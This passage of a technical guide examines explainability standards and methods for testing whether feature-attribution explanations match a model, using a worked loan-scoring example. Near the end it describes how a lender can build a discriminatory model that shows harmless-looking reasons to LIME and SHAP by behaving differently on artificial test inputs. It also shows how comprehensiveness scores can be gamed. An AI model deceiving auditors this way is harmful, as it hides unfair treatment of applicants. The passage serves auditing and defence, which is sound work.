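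An assessor can verify all of this by inspecting the toy and its paperwork, but finding out whether a child who has heard the announcement still thinks the bear loves her would require validation with children.

### A specification for the loan system

In the loan example, the reviewer is a user. The applicant is harder to place. She does not operate the system, so she might belong with the public, but the public levels cover notices and recorded data and would not entitle her to a reason for the refusal. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a specification on explainability, describes a loan applicant as an end user, so it seems fair to give her the users' level 3 as well.

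| Group | Levels | What the bank requires | What it leaves out, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, as user | 1, 3, 4 | A manual that lists known failures, including mixed-up customer records; the reasons for each refusal; a form for rerunning an application with changed inputs | Level 2, because a simulation of the manual adds little with three inputs |
| Applicant, as user and member of the public | User 3; public 1 and 2 | Notice that a model scores her; a list of the data it uses and where they came from; the reasons in her letter | User level 4, because the reviewer can run "what if" questions for her |
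| The bank's model validators, as certifiers | 3 | The formula, the code, the test files and the test results | Nothing that they need to repeat the tests |
| Investigators | 4 | A time-stamped log of inputs, score, decision, reasons and the reviewer's actions | Level 5, because an ordinary table can display three inputs |
| Lawyers | 4 | The quality certificate, risk assessment, governance procedures and audit trails | Level 5, because the audit trails already cover the likely disputes |

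Another bank could reasonably choose different levels. If it used a model with hundreds of inputs, for example, it would probably want the visualisation tools.

The entries still need tests, and for "what if" questions the bank can state the right answers in advance. For the applicant with all three problems, the form must show 0.45 and an approval when the tester removes only high debt, 0.25 and an approval when she removes only missed payments, and 0.75 and a refusal when she removes only short employment. There are eight possible applicants with three inputs each, so 24 reruns cover every change to one input.

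Since level 4 includes level 3, the bank has to name the logging standard it means, which nextVac failed to do. It should also require the log to identify the customer record behind each input, which would reveal missed payments that belong to somebody else.

No level requires that an override work. A log at level 2 would record that the reviewer pressed "approve," but the system would meet the standard even if pressing it changed nothing. Requirements for intervention have to come from other standards, such as IEEE 7009 on fail-safe design and ISO/IEC TS 8200 on controllability.

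### What a level certifies

A level requires information to be honest as well as available. Winfield and colleagues explain that the definition includes the word "honest" so that false or deceptive information cannot comply. If the loan system falsely attributes the refusal to short employment, it breaks the standard.

In their description, the assessor determines only whether the property required at each level is "demonstrably present," so a false explanation can pass. She opens a refusal, presses the "why" button and reads "short employment." The function exists and its answer makes sense, so she records level 3. She would have to run the model to discover that the answer is false, and the description of the level does not require this. The false reason could then end up in the investigators' log, which also records reasons at level 4.

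In 2021 the "why" function was beyond the state of the art for robots, according to Winfield and colleagues, so having one was an achievement. Today a provider can attach a language model to almost any system and get a fluent answer to every "why" question, which makes the level much easier to reach and the missing test more important.

The working group discussed whether a plain log is enough or whether the information also needs context, as in an explanation. The objection to adding context was that the system then has to interpret events, which can introduce bias or error. Winfield and colleagues also cite a study in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. A higher level for users is therefore not always safer.

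The bank can close the gap by adding the faithfulness check from the loan example, which requires that the decision stay the same when the inputs left out of the explanation change. The explanation "short employment" fails because an applicant with short employment and no other problem scores 0.15 and gets the loan. "Missed payments and high debt" passes because the applicant's score is at least 0.75 regardless of how long she has been employed.

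### IEEE's other work on explanation

IEEE 2894-2024 is a guide to explainable AI, approved in February 2024. It covers what explainable AI is, which methods suit which applications, and how to evaluate the performance of those methods (IEEE, 2024). An IEEE guide suggests approaches without requiring any of them, so a provider cannot fail to comply with it.

The scope of the last subject is also unclear. IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) promised "measurable solutions" for evaluating the explainability of AI systems, with healthcare and finance among the use cases. But it then lists availability, resiliency, accuracy, safety, security and privacy, which are qualities of the AI system. A loan model could score well on all six while its explanations were wrong. A bank that receives an evaluation "according to IEEE 2894" should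 ask which measure the provider used and whether that measure compares the explanation with the model.

P2976 is more ambitious and would set mandatory and optional requirements for calling a method or system explainable, with one class for partially explainable systems and another for fully or strongly explainable ones. The project has been slow. IEEE's *Standard for XAI* (2021), its first authorisation, set July 2024 as the target for finishing the draft and was due to expire at the end of 2025. One reason it gave for the project was that numerous products were claimed to be explainable but no standard existed for classifying them. The 2021 plan also emphasised interoperability, meaning the transfer of AI systems from one implementation to another, and included a machine-readable schema for the requirements.

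In November 2025 the IEEE reauthorised the project under a new title, *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The new scope keeps the two classes but no longer mentions the schema. P2976 is still a project, so a provider cannot yet show that its product is "fully explainable" under it.

Even a finished standard of this kind might not answer the bank's question, because a class applies to a system or method and the applicant needs a true statement about one decision. The loan formula would be a good candidate for the higher class because anyone can read it, but the software that writes the refusal letters could still get the reason wrong.

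The IEEE also runs a certification program, CertifAIEd, which covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE SA presents IEEE 7001 as a complement to it. The program analyses the "drivers" that help transparency emerge in a system and the "inhibitors" that prevent it. IEEE (2022) describes up to three levels of criteria, which assessors can tailor to the use because a toy and a loan model need different evidence. Two products with the same mark may therefore have met different criteria, so a buyer would learn more from the list of criteria and the evidence for each than from the mark.

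### Matching the effort to the harm

IEEE 1012, a general standard on verification and validation for systems, software and hardware, gives each function an integrity level from 1 to 4 so that effort is not wasted checking every function with equal care. The level depends on how serious the consequences of a failure would be and how likely the failure is. Higher levels require more verification and validation tasks and more rigour. The standard also describes how an organisation can make its checkers independent of the developers in technique, management and budget.

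In the standard's example scheme, consequences range from negligible to catastrophic. A failure that could kill someone is rated level 3 or 4 even if it is infrequent, while one that only inconveniences an operator is never rated above level 2. An insulin pump delivering the wrong dose would rank near the top.

The loan system's level is more debatable. If the bank regards a wrongly refused loan as a moderate financial loss, the level can be from 1 to 3, depending on how often the bank expects it to happen. If the bank considers that the applicant may lose a house, the loss is major and the level can reach 4. The bank could also assign different levels to different functions. The link that carries an override to the ledger might need a higher level than the "what if" form, because a known error stays in place if the link fails.

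IEEE-USA's *Practical Strategies for Regulation and Risk Management from the IEEE1012 Standard* (2023) proposes applying this approach to AI regulation. The approach is appealing because engineers already know the method and the duties would grow with the possible harm. Estimating the likelihood of failure will be difficult, though, because a loan model lacks the failure history of a machine part, and its error rate can change when a different group of people starts to apply. A cautious bank could choose the level based on the consequences alone until it has its own records.

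### The ISO/IEC documents

ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods of explanation and where they fit in the life of an AI system. Clause 7.4, on verification and validation, separates evaluating the explanation component from using explanations to evaluate the rest of the system. This distinction helps when reading a provider's test report. If developers used SHAP to discover that their model relied on a faulty input, they used explanations to evaluate the model. That is good evidence of careful development, but it does not test whether SHAP's numbers were right for each applicant. The specification has about two pages on evaluating the explanation component and about 25 on the methods themselves.

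Two of its definitions can serve as a basis for requirements. *Behavioural accuracy* is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. *Simulatability* is people's ability to work through the information mentally and arrive at the output. The bank can measure behavioural accuracy by computer. To measure simulatability, it can give reviewers an explanation and some files and ask them to predict the model's decisions.

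The loan model shows why a percentage for behavioural accuracy needs care. One way to calculate it is to treat the explanation as a rule and count how many of the eight possible applicants it gets right:

| Rule taken from the explanation | All eight applicants | The two refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if missed payments and high debt | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Refuse if missed payments | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
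| Refuse if short employment | 4 of 8 | 1 of 2 |
| Refuse nobody | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 |

The rule "refuse nobody" would meet a threshold of 75% across all eight types, even though it explains no refusals. If the requirement were instead a perfect score on the refusals alone, "refuse if missed payments" would pass despite being wrong about two people who got their loans. A usable requirement therefore has to specify which cases count as well as the score needed. At a real bank, some of the eight types would be more common than others, so the bank would have to decide whether to weight them by how often they apply.

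ISO/IEC 42119-3 covers verification and validation analysis, which it divides into formal methods, simulation and evaluation. The draft went back to its committee in October 2025 and was followed by a second final draft, listed as 42119-3.2 (ISO/IEC, 2026). The 2025 draft treats this analysis as a complement to ordinary testing. A published companion, TS 42119-2, covers testing itself and bases the choice of tests on the system's risks (ISO/IEC, 2025).

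The formal methods are the most exact part of the draft. To check a requirement, the engineer writes the model and the opposite of the requirement as mathematical constraints, then has a program called a solver search for a case that satisfies them all. For example, to check that the loan model never refuses anyone without missed payments, the engineer sets M to 0 and has the solver look for a risk of 0.50 or more. The formula becomes 0.10 + 0.10D + 0.05E, which cannot exceed 0.25, so no such case exists and the requirement is proved. If the requirement were instead that everyone with missed payments is refused, the solver would return a counterexample, the applicant with missed payments and no other risk factors, who scores 0.40.

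ISO/IEC want such a method to be sound, meaning that whatever it reports as true is true, and complete, meaning that it reports every requirement that is true. For a bank, an unsound method is worse than an incomplete one, because it gives false assurance, while an incomplete method only leaves some questions open. Even basic requirements can take too much computing to check on deep neural networks, so engineers have to balance soundness against completeness. The draft is less exact about explanations. Its annex on evaluating the explainability of classification models is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements, and the evaluation is qualitative.

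ISO/IEC 42105 gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems and overlaps with prEN 18229-3, the draft European standard on the same subject. Because ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, a bank can use it to plan the reviewer's work but would still have to set its own pass mark for her performance.

### From a quality to a measurement

The definitions of verification and validation given earlier come from NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), which is an outline. NIST collected comments on it until September 2025 and planned to turn it into a full draft, which the American committee for AI standards could then propose to ISO/IEC. The outline has no required methods because NIST thinks the field is changing too quickly to set any.

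A tester has to turn a word like "explainable" into variables that she can measure. A test in NIST's sense follows a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. The requirement "The explanation is clear" doesn't allow such a test, but she could test a requirement that "nine out of ten reviewers who read the explanation predict the model's decision correctly on files they have not seen."

A testable criterion can leave out part of the original requirement. In NIST's example, an organisation wants to measure the security of an AI system but tests only the model, which leaves out the surrounding infrastructure. A bank would make the same mistake if it defined "the reviewer can override the model" as "the button responds," because the test would miss an overnight job that restores the model's refusal. NIST also notes that narrower concepts tend to give more consistent results, but the evaluator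 learns less from them. Some requirements cannot be turned into testable criteria, and for these NIST would allow an evaluator to assess the broader concept directly, for example with a survey, and accept less precision.

NIST wants test reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why the evaluators made their choices. It ties results to the time of testing, since the system and its surroundings change. A bank could require all of this in a contract without waiting for the standard.

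The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Status | What it makes testable | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Published standard | Whether each group has the information its level requires | Which levels to require; a test that the information is true |
| IEEE 2894-2024 | Published guide | Depends on the measures the user selects | The measures and the pass marks |
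| IEEE P2976 | Project, authorised again in November 2025 | Planned: whether a system is partially or fully explainable | Everything, until publication |
| IEEE 1012 | Published standard | Whether the checks carried out fit the integrity level | Judging the consequences and the likelihood |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published specification, 2025 | Behavioural accuracy and simulatability, once the user adds a method | The cases, the measures and the pass marks |
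| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Second final draft, 2026 | Exactly stated properties of a model, by formal methods | Stating the properties; a numerical test of explanations |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance document; buyers should confirm its current stage | Little without added criteria | The reviewer's pass mark |
| NIST outline | Outline for comment, 2025 | Nothing directly; it describes how to build a test | The variables, methods and limits |

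### Procedures without thresholds

One objection to the last column is that an organisation can follow these documents' procedures for specifying, assessing and evaluating and still have explanations that are often wrong, because none of them sets a limit on how often explanations can be wrong. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) gives a reason to expect this, predicting that industry's strong influence in standards bodies will lead them to favour transparency that demonstrates compliance over transparency that empowers users. In many sectors the provider also certifies itself, so it would both set the acceptable error rate and decide whether it had met it.

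The usual reply, as with the laws, is that thresholds depend on the use. Winfield and colleagues argue that how much transparency is adequate depends on the harm a failure could cause, and NIST argues that a general standard can only supply a framework. Suppose an explanation method gives the true reason in 95% of cases. A bank that refuses 20,000 people a year would send 1,000 of them a false reason. A clinic that used the same method on 40 scans would get two false explanations, but these might matter more than the bank's 1,000 if a doctor operated because of them.

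But this reply only justifies leaving out the number. A standard could still require each organisation to choose, publish and justify a threshold and report the result, much as nextVac had to justify the levels it left out. IEEE 1012, a general standard, goes some way towards this by tying the amount of checking to the harm, whatever the product.

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* suggests assessing the AI system and its explanation tool as one unit, and raises the question of whether the entire system needs recertification when one component changes. Explanations should usually be retested after such a change, since an update to either the loan model or the letter-writing software can make a previously accurate reason false.

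With these pieces the bank can write a requirement with a threshold, such as "In a random sample of 300 refusals, the stated reasons shall determine the decision in every case. The provider shall repeat the test after any change to the model or the explanation software." If 1% or more of all refusals had false reasons, a random sample of 300 would have a less than 5% chance of containing none of them. Finding none is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below 1%, which at this bank would mean fewer than 200 letters with false reasons a year.

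## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

To test a feature attribution, a tester changes an input, runs the model again and compares the result with the explanation. Some versions of this test can rule out a bad explanation method in an afternoon, while others require training new models, so it makes sense to start with the quicker ones.

### Calculating Shapley values

The tester first needs an explanation to test. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the payoff is the difference between the applicant's risk and the risk at some reference values, and the players are the inputs. The value for input i is:

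φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum is over every group S of inputs that excludes i. The term v(S) is the risk the model predicts when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have their reference values. The formula amounts to changing the inputs from their reference values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each change adds to the predicted risk.

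For the woman with missed payments (M), high debt (D) and short employment (E), with 0 as the reference for each input, there are six orders:

| Order | M adds | D adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, E | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| M, E, D | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| E, M, D | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| D, M, E | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| D, E, M | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| E, D, M | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.05 |

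The 0.25 from the product term goes to whichever of M and D comes second, so on average each gets half of it. The three values add up to 0.70, the whole difference in risk.

A model with 30 inputs has more than a billion groups of inputs to evaluate, so software such as Kernel SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of them. Because the sample is random, the results can vary between runs, so the first test is to run the software twice and compare the results.

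### Repeatability and stability

An explanation is repeatable if the software gives the same one each time for the same file and the same model. A common measure is the overlap between the top k inputs in two runs, A and B:

J = (number of inputs in both A and B) / (number of inputs in A or B)

If one run lists missed payments and high debt and the next lists missed payments and short employment, J is 1/3. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses this measure to audit explanations of models that detect attacks on computer networks. For a refusal letter, J should be 1, because the applicant should get the same reasons whenever the bank produces the letter. A provider can force this result by fixing the seed of the random number generator, but then the software just repeats the same estimate, which may be poor. The tester should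 vary the seed and increase the number of samples until the reasons stop changing.

Stability concerns small changes to the file. The tester makes n slightly altered copies x′ of the file x and averages how far the attributions move:

sensitivity = average of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time with its average. They used 32 datasets, three types of model and 20 altered copies of each file. LIME was generally the most stable. Its mean sensitivity (lower is more stable) was 0.181, compared with 1.362 for Kernel SHAP, in one group of well-performing models on files that every model classified correctly. But LIME was less faithful than Kernel SHAP in the same group, averaging about 0.13 on a scale from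 −1 to 1, while Kernel SHAP averaged 0.28.

Stability is not evidence of faithfulness, because software that printed "short employment" on every refusal would be perfectly stable and repeatable. A faithful explanation must also change when the model's behaviour does. For example, if the applicant pays off her debt, the Shapley value of her missed payments falls from 0.425 to 0.30, because the product term no longer applies. Worst cases also matter. Pereira and colleagues found that in one group, feature ablation's maximum sensitivity reached 72.6, although its average sensitivity never exceeded 0.862.

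### Randomising the model

If an explanation stays the same when the tester scrambles the model, it cannot be describing the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and applied them to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly affected the model's decision.

In the first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either cumulatively from the output layer down or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels. They compared the maps using rank correlations and two measures of image similarity.

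Simple gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, since their maps hardly changed even after randomisation had erased what the network had learned. Their maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, a person could still make out the bird in the picture after several rounds of randomisation. The correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps had dropped to zero by then, a change that anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

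Later work qualified the earlier findings about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the test images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, for all the methods it tested that leave the gradients unmodified, the explanations changed when the model's weights were randomised, although the results depended on the randomisation technique. A provider therefore has to test its own model and cannot rely on a pass published for a different kind of model.

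The loan version takes a few minutes. The tester swaps the roles of M and E in the formula:

risk = 0.10 + 0.05M + 0.10D + 0.30E + 0.25DE

The applicant still scores 0.80, but short employment now has a Shapley value of 0.425 and missed payments only 0.05. If the software still names missed payments first, its reasons do not come from the model. A pass is weak evidence on its own because random reasons would also change, but the repeatability test would already have ruled those out.

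### Deletion and insertion curves

The next tests measure whether the highest-ranked inputs affect the score. *RISE* (2018) introduced the now common form of the deletion and insertion metrics. For deletion, the tester removes inputs from the highest ranked to the lowest and records the score after each step. If the explanation is good, the score drops early, so the area under the score curve is small. For insertion, the tester starts with all inputs removed and adds them back in the same order. With a good explanation, the score rises early, so the area is large.

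Removing an input from the loan model means setting it to 0. Removing inputs in the true order, M, D, E, lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.25, then 0.15, then 0.10. The area under this curve, scaled to a width of 1, is (0.80/2 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10/2) / 3 = 0.283. A false explanation that ranks short employment first gives risks of 0.80, 0.75, 0.20 and 0.10, and an area of 0.467. The true order also does better on insertion, scoring 0.533 compared with 0.350 for the false one.

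However, the tester could replace the applicant's values with those of someone the bank would approve, rather than with 0. For example, they could use a person with missed payments and short employment but low debt, who scores 0.45, the closest to the limit of any approved type.

| Order of removal | Risk, replacing with 0 | Area | Risk, replacing with the approved applicant's values | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
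| M, D, E | 0.80, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.283 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.625 |
| D, M, E | 0.80, 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.80, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.508 |
| E, M, D | 0.80, 0.75, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.467 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.45 | 0.742 |

The false order ranks last both times, but the best order changes. When the comparison is with the approved applicant, only debt differs, so the Shapley value becomes 0.35 for debt and 0 for missed payments.

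*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines this choice for American refusal notices. It favours a reference tied to the standard for approval, preferably close to the cutoff, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan rather than approved it. One example method in the official commentary on Regulation B also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that permits several references, but they illustrate it with a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each input.

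Their argument is persuasive for an applicant who wants to know what to improve. But if the missed payments in the loan example belong to another customer with the same name, a letter that mentions only debt gives nobody a reason to check the record. Shanklin and colleagues themselves count error correction among the purposes of the notice. A bank could address this by using the near-limit reference for the letter and showing the reviewer the results for both references.

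The problem also affects linear models, which have no product terms. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that even for a linear model, the optimal explanation method can depend on the baseline, the value that replaces an input. Suppose a model's output is 2a + b, and a file has a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to 0 lowers the output by 2 and setting b to 0 lowers it by 5, so b matters more. Adding random noise to a moves the output twice as much as adding the same amount to b, so now a matters more. Methods that multiply the weight by the input's value are optimal when inputs are set to 0, and methods that report only the weight are optimal when noise is added.

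Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on the baseline, so a provider could choose the baseline that gives its product the best score. Insertion rankings were steadier, but misleadingly so, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images that looked very unlike the training data. Methods therefore scored well mainly by getting the model past these images quickly.

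Deletion in general can produce unrealistic inputs. All eight loan applicants could exist, but a real file with the income set to 0 and the mortgage payments left in place does not describe a realistic applicant, and the model's score for it may be meaningless. Picard and colleagues found that existing baselines that removed more information also made the images less realistic. They propose using optimisation to generate a baseline for each model. *Learn to Rank* (2026) instead averages its scores over three baselines: black, the mean colour and a blurred image. Averaging makes it harder to pick a baseline that makes an explanation look good, but it also hides disagreements between baselines, so a bank should ask for the results for each one.

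### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A refusal letter usually lists a few reasons without ranking every input. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for explanations of this kind. If s(x) is the model's score for the full file and R is the set of reasons, then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the score should fall when the reasons go. Low sufficiency is good, because the reasons alone should nearly reproduce the score. (The name is confusing, since the number measures what is missing.) With removed inputs set to 0:

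| Stated reasons | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and high debt | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 |
| Missed payments | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Short employment | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| All three | 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |

The last row has the best scores, but it lists every input, which explains nothing, so the tester should compare only lists of the same length. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a related correction for language models by adjusting the scores for how much information each method is expected to remove.

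The scores also need to be compared with those of a random list. A comprehensiveness of 0.65 is only 0.10 above the average for the three possible pairs of reasons. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their measures over lists containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in a text, and included random word scores in the comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, attention weights 0.129 and random scores 0.058. But attention weights agreed better than LIME with the passages that people had marked as evidence, so the more plausible explanation was less faithful by this measure. On another dataset, e-SNLI, attention weights had a worse sufficiency score than random words (0.583 against 0.487).

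These measures can be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) added a procedure that detects whether the model's input is normal text or text that the test has altered. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of random explanations from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's F1 score, a measure of how well it classifies, stayed at 58.2. A bank should be cautious with any provider that advertises a comprehensiveness score and also controls the model.

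### Retraining after removal

When the score falls after a deletion, either the removed inputs mattered or the altered file was too unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by the importance the explanation assigned them, then replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an average colour. For each setting, they trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images.

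Removing pixels at random showed how large the second cause can be. The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. After the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network trained on such images still reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network. With retraining, the basic explanation methods they tested did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did much better.

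They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carried information. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed inputs, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all 12 useless inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

ROAR has weaknesses too. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the removed pixels as clues. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias related to how blurry the explanation maps are. For a bank, the most serious limitation is one that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge: the retrained model is not the one that made the decision. Suppose the bank sends a reminder letter after every missed payment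 and records the letter in the customer's file. If the tester removes missed payments from the data, a retrained model can use the letters instead and be just as accurate, even if the original model never used them. ROAR is therefore useful for comparing explanation methods across a dataset, but it is poor evidence of why a particular model refused a particular person.

### Models with known reasons

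All of these tests are indirect because nobody knows the right explanation in advance. A tester can avoid this problem by building a model whose reasons she knows, such as the loan formula. If SHAP software does not return values close to 0.425, 0.225 and 0.05 for that formula, there is an error in the software or its settings. She can also plant a reason in a copy of a complex model, for example by making it refuse every application whose number ends in 7. An explanation method fails this test if it reports "high debt" for those refusals.

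Planting a known pattern in the data is a weaker test of explanations than planting it in the model, because the model may not learn the pattern fully. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial tables with 5 informative inputs and 15 columns of noise, and calculates the true attributions from the process that generated the data. But its network classified 92.1% of the test cases correctly in the simplest version, so it had not learned the process perfectly. Where the network went wrong, a faithful explanation should differ from the "true" attributions. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises this objection to such benchmarks and uses handcrafted models instead. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) likewise defines the correct explanation as whatever influences the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a false correlation.

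A method that works on small handmade models might still fail on the bank's model, which has 300 inputs. The tester can reduce this doubt by planting several different rules in copies of the bank's model, but she can plant only the kinds of rule she thinks of.

### When explanation methods disagree

A tester who cannot establish the right answer might run a second explanation method and see whether the two agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked how often they do. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, of whom 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about whether the methods named the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same direction of effect, and not about whether the numbers matched. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures,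 including:

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (number of inputs in the same position in both top-k lists) / k

For example, the lists "missed payments, high debt" and "short employment, missed payments" have a feature agreement of 1/2 and a rank agreement of 0.

They then compared six methods on several datasets. The COMPAS data has seven inputs about criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. When explaining a neural network on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 inputs and 1,000 loan applicants. On news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. However, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on image regions, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

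Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because switching off one input at a time shows how far the risk would fall if only that input changed, while Shapley values divide the whole difference among the inputs. Methods that share an unsuitable baseline can also agree and still be wrong. A second method is most useful for finding files that somebody should examine more closely.

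### When the tests disagree

The faithfulness metrics conflict as well. Infidelity, one of the best-known, compares the fall in risk that the attributions predict with the fall that actually occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

The predicted fall is the sum of the attributions for the removed inputs, and a lower result is better. The average depends on which removals the tester includes:

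| Attributions for M, D, E | Removing one input at a time | Removing all three together |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley: 0.425, 0.225, 0.05 | 0.0104 | 0 |
| Switching off: 0.55, 0.35, 0.05 | 0 | 0.0625 |

Either set of numbers can win, with the same model, applicant and metric.

Audits of the metrics suggest that this is common. *DocXEval* (2026), a study of models that read documents, correlated the rankings that different faithfulness metrics gave to explanation methods. One metric had moderate correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with others, while two had no correlation with any of the rest. An explanation method can also resemble the metric too closely. Pereira and colleagues found that feature ablation often scored 0.98 or more on a metric that itself works by replacing inputs. They attribute the high scores to this shared logic. On a second metric, the three explanation methods they compared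 scored almost the same.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree, which is sensible but leaves the bank with conflicting numbers and no way to choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues offer a better starting point. They reconstruct eight metrics and show that each depends on three choices: which altered files to compare, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They think the metrics differ mostly because "faithful" doesn't specify what the explanation is supposed to mean. A list of reasons could mean that the decision depends on those reasons, or that they are enough to produce it.

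They give an example in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise an applicant's score by 4 points, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. (The points are log-odds, a rescaling of probability.) Shapley values give 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a letter with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either late payments or enquiries. If the bank had misrecorded the applicant's credit use, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

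Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also favor different reasons here. Removing credit history lowers the score by 4 and removing late payments lowers it by 3, so credit history is the more comprehensive reason. Keeping only late payments preserves 3 points of the score and keeping only credit history preserves none, so late payments are the more sufficient reason.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice bears on the choice of metric but does not settle it. They give the example of a model that applies a penalty if either of two problems is present. Correcting only one would not help an applicant who has both, so a bank that always reported the input whose correction would help most would name neither. A bank can still write down which claim it makes in its letters and choose the metric that tests that claim before it sees which metric gives the better score.

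### Models built to show harmless reasons

The maker of a model can also deliberately make its explanations misleading. Krishna and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues (2020) showing that a discriminatory model can be built so that LIME and SHAP produce harmless-looking explanations of it.

These methods can give misleading results because they test the model on altered files, many of which are unrealistic. A lender could build a model that refuses applicants based on their neighbourhood when a file looks real and on their debt when it looks artificial. LIME's explanations would then mostly reflect the model's response to debt. Deletion tests would also miss the use of neighbourhood if they used the same kind of altered file.

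The best protection is to test with applications that could belong to real people. The tester takes a refused application, changes only the neighbourhood to another that occurs with similar incomes and debts, and checks whether the decision changes. She should also confirm that the model she tests is the one in use, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the two model files. A dishonest lender can't hide how the three-input loan model behaves, because the tester can run all eight possible applicants. With hundreds of inputs she can run only a sample, so a determined cheat might still go undetected.

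### The case for interpretable models

Many of these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She reasoned that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, the opaque model would be unnecessary. She also disputed the claim that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as loan files.

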